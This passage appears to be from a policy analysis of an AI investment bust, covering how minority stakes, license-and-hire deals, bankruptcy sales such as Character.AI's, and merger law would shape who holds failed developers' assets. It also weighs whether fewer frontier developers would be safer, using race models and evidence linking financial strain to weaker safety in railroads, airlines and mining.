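A *minority stake* leaves the developer with its own managers but can change what they are free to do. After the listing, Amazon was due to own 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Most of those shares have no votes, but they still affect incentives. Suppose Google and Anthropic would each earn $100 from a customer. If Google takes that customer from Anthropic, it gains $100 but loses about $14 through its stake. This gives Google a small reason to compete less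 hard, which would grow with the stake.

In February, Amazon also agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), so Amazon has an interest in two rivals. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, sees such stakes as hedges that the large companies keep below a controlling share to avoid regulators' attention.

The conditions attached to an investment can matter more than its size. In 2025, AI Now reported that Microsoft was entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue, had access to its technology and could effectively block its conversion into a for-profit company. The restructuring later went ahead and left the nonprofit foundation in control of the business, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) describes. But OpenAI had to reach an agreement with Microsoft, which was its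 shareholder, supplier and competitor. A developer short of cash might have to give a shareholder like this even more, such as a veto over selling the company to anyone else.

The third route is to *license and hire*. The buyer pays a startup for the right to use its technology and hires its leaders and researchers. The startup keeps its name, shareholders and existing models, and can use the license fee to repay investors, but the people who would have trained its next model now work for the buyer. Microsoft did this in 2024 with Inflection, which had trained its own large models. Microsoft hired most of the staff and made Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, head of its consumer AI business. Press reports put the payment at about $650 million. Suleyman, who had earlier co-founded DeepMind, left Google in 2022 and started Inflection that year, so most of the new competitor's staff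 had moved to another large company within about two years of its founding.

This kind of deal would be especially attractive in a bust because the buyer doesn't have to take on the startup's debts or compute commitments. For the same reason, it would be easier to do with a smaller developer than with a large one. If a cloud company hired most of OpenAI's researchers, OpenAI could no longer earn enough to pay suppliers with contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and those suppliers would almost certainly sue.

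### If spending only slows

Suppose the four hyperscalers spend about as much in 2027 as in 2026, instead of the trillion dollars Fitzgerald expects. Chip companies would suffer first, because their sales depend on each year's orders. Nvidia would probably have to cut prices or guarantee more of its customers' rents. Total compute would keep growing, since the new chips would add to those already installed.

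In the cloud layer, the hyperscalers' free cash flow would improve. Weaker neoclouds would pay more to borrow and some would merge, but most data centers would still have customers.

All the frontier developers could continue, though one might choose to leave. Patience notes that Meta has no cloud business or sales force to sell Muse Wonder, and it gives away its other new model. Its shareholders might ask why it trains both. SpaceX might earn more by renting out its chips than by using them.

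Frontier developers would also look for revenue in applications, where they are already strong. Menlo estimates that sales of their coding tools grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while other companies' sales grew to $10 billion. An independent coding company might therefore pay less for compute but face more aggressive competition from frontier developers.

The clearest sign of this scenario would be flat spending guidance from the hyperscalers in early 2027. Rents for new chips would fall slowly, and OpenAI would still be able to raise money, but on worse terms than it wanted.

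### If lenders pull back

Lenders could lose confidence even while customers still want compute. Neoclouds would run short of cash first, because they have to keep refinancing their loans. Some of the hyperscalers' projects would be exposed too. Technology companies often build data centers through separate legal entities whose debts don't appear on the parent company's balance sheet, a practice the AI Now Institute wants Congress or regulators to restrict. If lenders stopped financing those entities, the parent companies would have to use their own cash or build less.

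Chip companies would lose the neoclouds' orders, and Nvidia might have to pay out on its guarantees. The cloud layer would become more concentrated. Epoch AI found that five hyperscalers, counting Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If they bought another 5% of the world's compute from failing neoclouds, their share would reach 76%, though Oracle might be selling by then. In *What will an AI crash look like?*, Nandlall (2026) expects that utilities and infrastructure funds could also buy cheap assets, which would keep some data centers out of the hyperscalers' hands.

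A correction would affect frontier developers through their suppliers. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Oracle and CoreWeave rely heavily on borrowed money. Anthropic's main suppliers, Amazon and Google, are safer. A bankrupt supplier's data centers would probably keep running, so OpenAI might lose planned capacity before it lost capacity already in use. It would have to replace what it lost when few companies could afford to build data centers. That could push it toward a larger deal with Microsoft or Amazon, which would leave the number of developers unchanged but make OpenAI less independent.

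Application companies that use open models often buy them from small hosting companies. OpenRouter worked with 131 of them in 2026, up from 78, and many could disappear in a correction if they rent from neoclouds or depend on new investment. In *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue that control of infrastructure will determine whether large companies or entrepreneurs build future applications. The loss of these hosting companies would test that claim most directly.

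Chip rents and borrowing costs together can identify a correction driven by lenders. If a neocloud cannot sell its bonds while rents for its chips are still high, lenders have pulled back despite continued demand from customers. A failed refinancing at CoreWeave would be a much stronger signal of this than another fall in its share price.

### If expected revenue collapses

In the worst case, customers and investors decide that AI is worth much less than they thought. Business spending could then fall quickly. Menlo found that 55% of the added spending came from new budgets, which companies can usually cut more easily than existing ones. Agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, generate about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, and a customer can turn them off or switch them to a cheaper model in a day.

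Chip orders would drop sharply, as orders for telecom equipment did after 2000. *After the AI Crash* (2026) counts over 3,000 American data centers planned or under construction in March 2026, and many would never open. The hyperscalers would write off part of what they had spent. They would also have little reason to buy neoclouds' equipment, so more of it would go to lenders, utilities and funds at very low prices.

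Google would be the most secure frontier developer because it has its own chips and an enormous advertising business. Anthropic's savings would last until some time in 2029 even if the collapse came soon and halved its revenue, although Google and Amazon might use the slump to ask for better terms. Meta could continue if its managers still thought frontier models were essential to its other products. OpenAI would probably need a rescue, and its foundation would have to choose between a larger partner and a much smaller company. SpaceX would lose data center tenants just as its own models became harder to fund. It seems most likely that two or three companies would remain at the frontier, but a government rescue or unusually patient investors could keep a fourth there.

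Applications would be cheap to build but hard to sell. Startups that already had money could do well, as Google did after 2000, while new ones would struggle to raise it.

Several signs should appear together: Anthropic's revenue would fall, rents would fall for even the newest chips, and hyperscalers would cancel orders instead of delaying them as they had before. License-and-hire deals would become more common, and developers outside the top three would release smaller models or none.

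The frontier would also move more slowly. If the survivors halved their training budgets, companies a few months behind could catch up without spending more than they do now. Some of those companies would be Chinese, so the number of frontier developers in the world could recover even while the number in the United States stayed low.

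## Which rules decide who gets a failed company's assets?

Bankruptcy law and merger law would largely decide who ended up with a failed AI company's chips and models. Bankruptcy sales are meant to raise as much money as possible for creditors, which favors the richest bidder. Merger law can block the purchase if it would harm competition. The public gets something only if a government buys the assets or if a court or regulator attaches conditions to the sale.

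### Reorganization under Chapter 11

A bankrupt American company can close under Chapter 7 of the Bankruptcy Code and let a trustee sell what it owns. Under Chapter 11, it keeps operating, usually with the same managers, while it negotiates with its creditors. The filing stops most lawsuits and debt collection against the company. The company can borrow more by promising to repay new lenders before older ones. It then proposes a plan for what each group of creditors will receive. A court can sometimes impose the plan on a group that votes against it, which courts could not do in nineteenth-century receiverships.

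*Secured creditors* have a claim on particular property. Suppose a neocloud owes a lender $10 billion, backed by chips that are now worth $6 billion. The lender has first claim on the $6 billion. For the other $4 billion, it joins the ordinary creditors, who may get a few cents on the dollar. If the chips go to auction, the lender can usually make a *credit bid*, in which it pays with the debt it is owed instead of cash. A startup that wanted the chips would probably need at least $6 billion in cash to outbid the lender.

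Some developers lease their chips from separate companies, as Anthropic does under its Broadcom deal. Those chips would not be part of a bankrupt developer's property unless the court decided the lease was really a loan. Whoever bought the developer would have to keep paying the rent or find other chips.

A company in Chapter 11 can also choose which of its unfinished contracts to keep. To keep one, it must pay what it already owes under it and show that it can make future payments. It can usually transfer the contract to a buyer even if the contract forbids this, but transferring a patent or copyright license often requires the owner's consent.

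If a company in Chapter 11 rejects a contract, the other side can claim damages, but only as an ordinary creditor. For example, a cloud supplier might have $20 billion left on a compute contract with an AI developer and be able to rent the same computers to someone else for $15 billion. Its claim would be for about $5 billion, and if ordinary creditors get 20 cents on the dollar, it would receive $1 billion. The compute commitments that could bankrupt a developer may therefore also be the obligations Chapter 11 is best at removing.

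### How a court sold Character.AI

Reorganization can take a year or more, and an AI company could lose its best researchers in weeks. Section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a company sell its assets before creditors vote on a reorganization plan. The buyer normally takes them free of the seller's debts.

Character.AI, whose users talk to AI characters, filed for Chapter 11 on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds," according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Families had sued the company over suicides and self-harm among teenagers, so falling AI investment did not cause the failure.

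Much of Character.AI's talent had already left. Google paid $2.7 billion for a license-and-hire deal in 2024 (Siegler, 2026, *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*). In September 2026, Disney hired the chief executive, who took many of the technical staff along. The company contacted 28 potential buyers and received only one offer, which was unusable (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*). Its banker said lawsuits and regulators had put bidders off.

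A Section 363 auction often starts with a *stalking horse*, a bidder whose early offer sets a minimum price. Character.AI had two. Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of the technology, which left Character.AI free to sell the app, brand and models to another buyer. Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed one day earlier, as the stalking horse for those assets. Smirks and Pangs offered to pay $10 million in cash and take on some liabilities, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. If another bidder won, Smirks and Pangs would receive a $350,000 *breakup fee*.

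Character.AI tried to keep the new company's backer secret, but the judge made it disclose that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction but had to raise its offer to over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). About $24.7 million of that was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business* (2026). Disney won its license for the original $20 million. The court planned to consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

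The two bids total about $52 million, or 2% of what Google paid in 2024. Lawsuits explain some of the difference, but Google also hired staff, who could not be included in a court sale. If the judge approves the sale, a newcomer will get the app and its users, but two much larger companies already employ many of the people who built it.

### The dispute over users' chats

Bankruptcy law has a special rule for personal data. If a company's privacy policy forbids selling the data, the sale must either respect the policy or be reviewed by a *consumer privacy ombudsman*, an independent expert who advises the court. After that review, the court can approve the sale only if nobody has shown that it would break another law.

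Both sides therefore argued about what Character.AI's policy allowed. The company said the policy permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies called the policy "ambiguous" and asked for an ombudsman. On October 30 the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it. A month later, North Carolina's attorney general said the court had ordered a review, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

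By then 42 attorneys general had objected to the sale. The data included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. According to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026), the buyer would have had no duty to delete a user's data on request. The states argued that their own laws barred the sale and that the court should at least exclude children's conversations. The winning bid leaves out the accounts and data of users under 18, but adults' chats will move with the app.

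Character.AI's standard contract for bidders left out nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set in October (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The contract transferred everything "as is," so any further duties to users would have to come from the court's order or other laws.

A buyer may still get the value of the chats after they are removed from the sale if the company trained its models on them. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones 2026) argues that the court should wait until it knows how the company built its models and whether the company had a right to the data. The Federal Trade Commission has sometimes gone further, as in 2021, when it made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models built from users' pictures. An order like that would protect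 users but prevent the models from being sold to repay creditors.

### What is left to buy?

The value of a model's *weights*, or trained parameters, depends on how quickly the court can sell them. Suppose a model initially earns $4 billion a year above its running costs, and this rate halves every six months as better models appear. Its future earnings add up to about $2.9 billion, half of which would disappear during a six-month court case. The leading developer might pay little for the weights because it has a better model, while a company two years behind might want them badly but lack the chips to run them. Since weights are easy to copy, a court could also license them to several buyers, though each would probably pay less than for exclusive rights.

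The buyer of a failed company's assets can't buy its staff. The company can offer employees bonuses to stay, but bankruptcy law restricts these bonuses for executives, and California generally won't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. A rich rival can therefore hire the researchers without bidding for any assets. The company's model weights are then worth less to everyone because fewer people know how to improve them.

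Safety records include test results, reports of past incidents and known ways around a model's safeguards. They would fetch little at auction, but a buyer without them would have to rediscover the model's faults. The records could help people sue, so the seller and the buyer may both be reluctant to keep them. A court could require the seller to preserve them and hand them over with the weights.

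A sale may also end existing safeguards. Character.AI had voluntarily limited what minors could do on the platform, and the states warned that a buyer could remove those limits, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL SEEKS CONSUMER PROTECTIONS IN CHARACTER.AI BANKRUPTCY* (2026).

Bankruptcy law sets few limits on who can buy a failed company's assets. The court mainly checks that the buyer is acting in good faith and can pay, and does not normally test whether the buyer could run a powerful model safely. A foreign buyer may need to pass a national security review. California's frontier AI law, as passed in 2025, defines a developer as someone who trains a frontier model, so it might not cover a company that only bought a model's weights.

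### When can the largest rival buy?

American merger law applies to bankruptcy sales too. For large bankruptcy sales, the first waiting period is 15 days instead of the usual 30, though the government can extend it by asking for more information. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points to a total above 1,800.

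Suppose an insolvent frontier developer has 20% of its market. A hyperscaler with its own models has 30%, a smaller rival has 10%, and two other companies have 25% and 15%. The hyperscaler offers $40 billion for the developer and the smaller rival offers $12 billion. Buyers outside the market would pay $8 billion for the assets they could use.

| What happens to the developer | HHI afterward |
|---|---|
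| It reorganizes and keeps its customers | 2,250 |
| The smaller rival buys it | 2,650 |
| It closes and its customers spread out in proportion to the others' shares | About 2,890 |
| The hyperscaler buys it | 3,450 |

The guidelines presume that either purchase is harmful. A buyer can still rely on the *failing-firm defense*, which holds that a merger does no extra harm if the company would have stopped competing anyway. The defense has three conditions.

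The developer must face a "grave probability" of failure, which generally means that it will soon be unable to pay what it owes. Losses or falling sales alone are not enough. The invented developer meets this test because it is insolvent. In late 2026 Anthropic clearly would not meet it, and OpenAI probably would not either while investors were still funding it.

The developer's chances of reorganizing must also be dim or nonexistent, which is harder to show. If compute contracts are the main problem, the developer could reject the most expensive ones in Chapter 11 and keep operating. The hyperscaler would have to argue that researchers and customers would leave before a reorganization could work. The government would also want evidence that the developer had really tried to settle with its creditors.

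Finally, the hyperscaler must be the only available buyer. The developer has to look in good faith for reasonable offers that would do less harm to competition, and the guidelines count any offer above the assets' value outside the market as reasonable. The smaller rival's $12 billion offer exceeds that value, which is $8 billion, so the hyperscaler's defense fails, even though creditors would get $28 billion less. If the rival had offered $7 billion, the hyperscaler would have a much stronger case. The smaller rival could use the same defense if reorganization were hopeless and the hyperscaler were the only other bidder.

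Under the European Union's 2004 guidelines, regulators consider whether the company would soon have to leave the market, whether a less harmful buyer exists, and whether the assets would inevitably leave the market without the merger. The last condition would be difficult to meet in AI, because another company could rent the chips and license the weights. The guidelines have no separate test for reorganization. Under Britain's 2021 guidelines, regulators consider only whether the company would have left the market and whether there was a less harmful buyer for it or its assets.

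A company can also look certain to fail for only a short time. In April 2020, British regulators provisionally accepted that the food delivery company Deliveroo would fail without an investment from Amazon. By June, Deliveroo's finances had improved and the regulators dropped that reasoning, although they later approved the deal on other grounds. A frontier developer might look just as likely to fail in the worst month of a credit crisis.

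But waiting for better evidence is expensive. If the hypothetical developer lost $300 million a week, it would have to borrow $7.8 billion to get through a six-month review. The new lenders would be repaid first, leaving only $4.2 billion of the smaller rival's offer for everyone else. A bankruptcy court can consider such delays and prefer a lower bid that is more certain to close.

### Rules that would change the result

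License-and-hire deals are the easiest way around merger review. If the license is non-exclusive, they usually don't trigger an American merger filing. Governments could require companies to report these deals when they involve most of a developer's technical team. Britain already treats some of them as mergers, and its regulator reviewed and cleared Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff in 2024. Reviews can't make researchers stay at a failing company, and they could make investors less willing to fund startups by removing one way to recover their money.

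Regulators could also approve a purchase with conditions. The hyperscaler might have to license the failed developer's weights to competitors, or sell some of its compute contracts to the smaller rival. The buyer would pay less, and the remedy could fail if the company it is meant to help is weak. When Albertsons bought Safeway in 2015, regulators made the supermarkets sell 146 stores to Haggen, a much smaller chain. Haggen was bankrupt within months, and Albertsons bought some of the stores back.

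Governments could instead let the hyperscaler buy the developer but forbid it to favor its own models in its cloud. It would have to offer competing developers the same chips at the same prices. This could help every developer that rents compute, including those that were never for sale. But a cloud company's internal prices are hard to check, and having to share scarce chips would give it less reason to build data centers.

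A stricter version would ban cloud companies from selling their own models. Congress tried something similar in 1906, when it banned railroads from carrying most goods they produced themselves. Three years later, the Supreme Court ruled that a railroad could still carry coal from a company whose shares it owned. A modern ban would need to cover minority stakes, or cloud companies could keep much of the benefit through their shares in model developers.

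A government could also buy or rent idle compute after a bust for universities and small developers to use. At the glut price of 80 cents an hour used earlier, 100,000 H100s would cost about $700 million a year. They would provide about a sixth of the compute that SpaceXAI was using in December 2025, so they would suit research and smaller models better than frontier training. The government's demand would also keep rents higher for everyone else, and much of the money would go to the lenders who had financed the glut. By renting for a year or two instead of buying, the government would at least avoid owning chips that soon became obsolete.

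The strongest objection to blocking the richest buyer is that there may be no one else who will keep the company going. Amazon agreed to buy iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners, in 2022 but gave up in January 2024 after European regulators objected. iRobot immediately cut about a third of its staff. It went bankrupt in December 2025, and the business survived under its Chinese manufacturer, which was also its main creditor, but shareholders lost everything.

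A frontier developer would probably deteriorate faster than a vacuum cleaner company because its models need constant replacement. Regulators could reduce the risk by talking to possible buyers before a developer runs out of money. They could also let the developer borrow against its assets during the review, so a smaller bidder has time to raise the cash.

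## Would fewer frontier developers be safer?

Having fewer frontier developers would probably make AI safer if the survivors had plenty of money and the leader had no close rival. A bust is unlikely to create those conditions. It would remove some competitors, which could give the rest more time to test their models before release, but it would also leave some survivors short of money. In several other industries, companies short of money have had more accidents.

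### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models competition as a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

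A team with a capability of 0.8 that takes every precaution scores –0.2. A weaker team with a capability of 0.5 can beat it by cutting its safety level to 0.6, which gives it a score of –0.1.

A team's *enmity*, e, measures how much it minds losing. A team at 0 is just as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, while a team at 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level s and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε, but only if the team wins, so the expected cost is ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

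s = µ/(e × n),

or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Extra rivals make a team less careful because it is less likely to win, and so less likely to cause the disaster itself, while its gain from cutting corners stays the same. With µ and e both at 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

The paper's other formulas allow for teams that know more. This table gives the risk of disaster when e is 1:

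| µ | Whose capability each team knows | Five teams | Three teams | Two teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody's | 80% | 67% | 50% |
| 1 | Only its own | 83% | 75% | 67% |
| 1 | Everyone's | 83% | 75% | 67% |
| 10 | Nobody's | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | Only its own | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| 10 | Everyone's | 22% | 14% | 10% |

When µ is 1, a team that skips every precaution can make up for the largest possible gap in capability. When µ is 10, skipping every precaution makes up for only a tenth of the largest possible gap, so it seldom decides the race.

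Fewer teams usually mean less risk, but the fifth row shows an exception. A very capable team that knows only its own strength expects to win without taking risks, so it stays careful. The winner takes risks only if every team happens to be weak, which is less likely with five teams than with two.

If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e. Suppose e is 1 and three teams have capabilities of 3.0, 2.7 and 2.2. The leader is ahead by 0.3, so the risk of disaster is 70%. A merger that leaves two teams can lower or raise that risk. If the leader buys the second team and its own capability stays the same, its lead grows to 0.8 and the risk falls to 20%. If the second and third teams merge instead and reach a capability of 2.9, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%.

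AI developers know a lot about each other because they can test a rival's model as soon as it is on sale. If a bust left only Anthropic and OpenAI, and they were still as evenly matched as in late 2026, the race model would give no reason to expect either to become more careful.

Hostility between developers matters as much as how many there are. In the equation for s, enmity (e) and the number of teams (n) appear only as a product, so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 run the same risk as two with an enmity of 1. A bust that left two bitter rivals might therefore not reduce the risk at all. Shared ownership, such as Google's stake in Anthropic, could reduce it a little.

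These percentages are not forecasts. Nobody has measured µ or e for real companies, and a race with one winner poorly describes an industry in which several developers replace their models every few months. The model also leaves out customers, courts and governments that might punish a careless developer.

It also counts only the winner's risk, which may understate the case for having fewer developers. If each developer had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 4.9% with five developers and 2.0% with two, even if none of them were racing.

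### Cheating and falling behind

In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams compete over many rounds and split a fixed market in proportion to their speed. Skipping precautions makes a team faster, but if others find out that it did so, nobody uses its products.

Suppose that skipping precautions doubles a team's speed, and that teams split a market worth 100 a round in proportion to their speed. The only team to skip them would earn 33 instead of 20 in a field of five, and 67 instead of 50 in a field of two. If a team that is caught earns nothing that round, a 40% chance of discovery removes the gain from cheating among five teams, compared with 25% among two. This ignores the cost of precautions and the prize for winning the whole race. A smaller industry would therefore need less policing, as long as someone could still police it.

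Developers can also lower the stakes without merging. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends Armstrong and colleagues' model to include a promise to give away part of any enormous profits. A developer then gains less from winning, so it has less reason to take risks. Investors who had just lost money in a bust might be reluctant to allow such a promise.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested people and language models in a simple race between two companies. In each round, a company chooses between safe development, which costs money and moves it forward by 1, and unsafe development, which moves it forward by 1.5. The race ends after a hidden number of rounds, and the leader takes the prize. The more often the winner has chosen unsafe development, the more likely it is to suffer a setback. Language models followed more extreme strategies than people did, so they are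 poor substitutes for human decision-makers in this kind of research.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) varied the maximum risk of a setback. Neither this risk nor people's general attitude to risk made much difference to their choices. They responded to the state of the race, and falling behind pushed them toward unsafe development.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader takes risks because a rival is close, whereas the volunteers in this experiment took risks because they were losing. A bust could likewise leave a poorer developer trying to catch up with one or two rich ones. Volunteers in an invented race may not behave like a company's board, but the result is a reason not to judge safety by the leader alone.

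### Safety when companies run short of money

Precautions cost money now, while the accidents they prevent might not have happened for years. *The Economics of Railroad Safety* (Savage, 1998) explains why this tempts the owners of a company close to bankruptcy to skimp on precautions. They benefit from any savings immediately, and if an accident happens later, bankruptcy lets them avoid much of the cost.

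American railroads seem to have given in to this temptation in the 1960s. Savage describes a 1983 study by the economist Devra Golbe, who compared 90 of the larger railroads between 1963 and 1967. For the same amount of traffic, loss-making railroads had two-thirds more derailments and collisions than profitable ones. Struggling railroads had postponed track maintenance, which customers found hard to notice until the track got worse.

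Mergers can create similar pressure. In the mid-1990s, Union Pacific bought two other railroads and grew by 80%. To recover some of the cost, it cut dispatchers and supervisors, and delays and accidents soon increased. This time customers and the government noticed quickly and demanded changes.

The evidence on airlines is mixed. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with operating margins 7.6 percentage points higher had accident rates about 7.4% lower the following year, or 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The effect was larger when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, which makes it harder to argue that good managers ran some airlines both more profitably and more safely.

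Golbe found little relationship between profits and accidents in a 1986 study of 11 large airlines, according to Golbe and Filer's *Debt, Profitability, and Investment in Workplace Safety*. Accidents are so rare that a small sample can easily miss an effect. Airline size may also explain why Golbe's result differs from Rose's. Rose found the strongest effect at small airlines and no clear effect at the largest, the kind Golbe studied.

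The difference is clearer in data on less serious incidents at 26 airlines, where one extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4–8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines but about 1% more at large ones. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that regulators may watch them more closely. By analogy, a bust might affect safety at Google much less than at an independent developer.

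A later study by Madsen covers 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% gap between an airline's results and its target was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. The most dangerous time may therefore be when managers are close to a target and small savings could decide whether they reach it.

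*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) used a much larger dataset of 43,721 annual injury records, covering workplaces owned by 2,251 American companies between 2002 and 2009. It compared the same workplaces in different years and found that extra debt equal to about 22% of a company's assets was associated with 5.6% more injuries the following year.

Bad management could cause both debt and injuries, so Cohn and Wardlaw examined three events that changed how much cash companies had: a tax holiday in 2004, the credit crisis of 2007–08 and large swings in oil prices. For the credit crisis, they compared companies that had a lot of debt due within a year with similar companies that had less. Across the three events, the estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would reduce injuries by 8–12%. Each comparison has weaknesses, and the oil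 one includes only 19 affected companies, but something else is unlikely to explain all three results.

Filer and Golbe (2003), in *Debt, Operating Margin, and Investment In Workplace Safety*, found that companies with more debt had *safer* workplaces, though only when their profit margins were fairly low. But they measured safety by violations of official rules, and Cohn and Wardlaw point out that a company can cut spending in ways that cause injuries without breaking a rule. An AI developer could similarly run every test in its published policy while giving researchers less time to look for problems that no test covers.

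Pressure from creditors can make safety worse. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplaces became more dangerous after companies broke the terms of their loans and creditors pressed them to cut costs. An AI developer's creditors might include cloud companies, which usually care more about being paid than about the developer's safety research.

These studies are stronger evidence that a shortage of money harms safety than they are of the size of the effect in AI. Margins in Rose's data typically differed by 7.6 points, while OpenAI's operating loss in early 2026 was larger than its revenue. An unsafe airline also harms its own customers, who can choose another airline. But a criminal might use an AI model to harm people who have never dealt with its developer, so the developer loses less business when it is careless.

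A frontier developer also couldn't save itself by dismissing its safety staff, because compute costs far more than they do. But it might gain a lot by releasing a model sooner. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $185 million a day. If a new model raised that by a fifth, two more weeks of testing would delay more than $500 million in sales. That delay would be harder on a company short of cash, but a rich one with a close rival would also have a reason to hurry.

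### What developers have promised if a rival cuts corners

Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the capabilities they consider dangerous and the precautions they will take before a model reaches those capabilities. Some frameworks allow a developer to relax its precautions if a rival takes fewer.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets it adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more careful than the other developer. The requirement to remain more careful should prevent two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other, but the least careful developer can still lower the standard for the rest.

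Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic's policy once had an exception much like OpenAI's. In February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. Under the new policy, it would delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that one company's promises made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

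Fewer developers would mean fewer companies whose carelessness could trigger these exceptions. But one careless company is enough to trigger them, and it could be a Chinese company that an American bust had barely affected. Anthropic's condition also depends on how far ahead Anthropic is. If two developers survived and were about level, each could honestly say that it was not leading.

### Testing and staff during the boom

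Developers were already cutting safety work when money was plentiful. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine its newest models. One person who tested GPT-4 before its 2023 release had six months to do so. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. That may be true, but automated tests mostly look for problems someone has already thought of.

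Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a report on its safety tests about three weeks later. Google could easily have afforded to publish it sooner, so having fewer close rivals might have helped more than a larger budget.

Safety researchers also compete with their colleagues for compute. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team studying how to control AI systems smarter than people. The team broke up less than a year later, and Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, said it had struggled to get enough compute.

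In a slump, a developer might move chips from research to serving paying customers, and safety research would be easy to cut because it brings in little revenue. Anthropic's research budget is large enough that the company could cut other experiments first.

### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic's listing raised money and brought in shareholders who will see financial results every quarter but can't easily judge how well the company tests its models.

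Coal mining is a discouraging comparison. Gilje and Wittry (2021) found in *Is Public Equity Deadly?* that safety at American mines became much worse under publicly listed owners, mainly at the mines where productivity rose most. They attribute this partly to managers knowing more than shareholders about conditions in the mines, and partly to private owners' ties to local communities. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw found that injury rates fell when ownership changed in the other direction, through buyouts, in which investors buy a whole company, usually with a lot of borrowed money. A change in who owns a company may therefore affect safety more than its debt does.

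Financial targets may explain some of this. The accounting researchers Caskey and Ozel found in 2017 that injury rates were higher at companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts. Like Madsen's airlines, these companies were close enough to a target for small savings to matter.

The founders' votes and the trust's power over the board give Anthropic's managers more freedom than most executives have to disappoint investors. But neither can stop the share price from falling, and a low price makes it harder to raise money or pay researchers in shares.

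A stock market listing has one clear benefit for safety. A listed company must tell investors about serious risks to its business, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Outsiders can therefore learn more about Anthropic than about a private developer, though mainly about risks that could cost shareholders money.

### What consolidation would gain and lose

Fewer developers could coordinate more easily. If every developer tested every other developer's models, going from five developers to three would cut the number of arrangements needed from ten to three. They could also agree on a delay more easily when all of them had found the same dangerous capability. Competition law makes such agreements risky, since a joint decision to delay products can look like a cartel. A small group could also make harmful agreements, such as to publish less about its failures.

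Larger companies might have more to spend on safety, but only if their revenue grew as their rivals disappeared. In the earlier example, a fall in customers' spending reduced the number of developers from five to three, but each still had revenue of about $36 billion. If each spent 2% of that on safety, the survivors' individual safety budgets would stay about the same, while the industry's total would fall from $3.6 billion to $2.2 billion. Some of the lost spending would have duplicated other companies' tests, but some would have funded ideas nobody else was trying.

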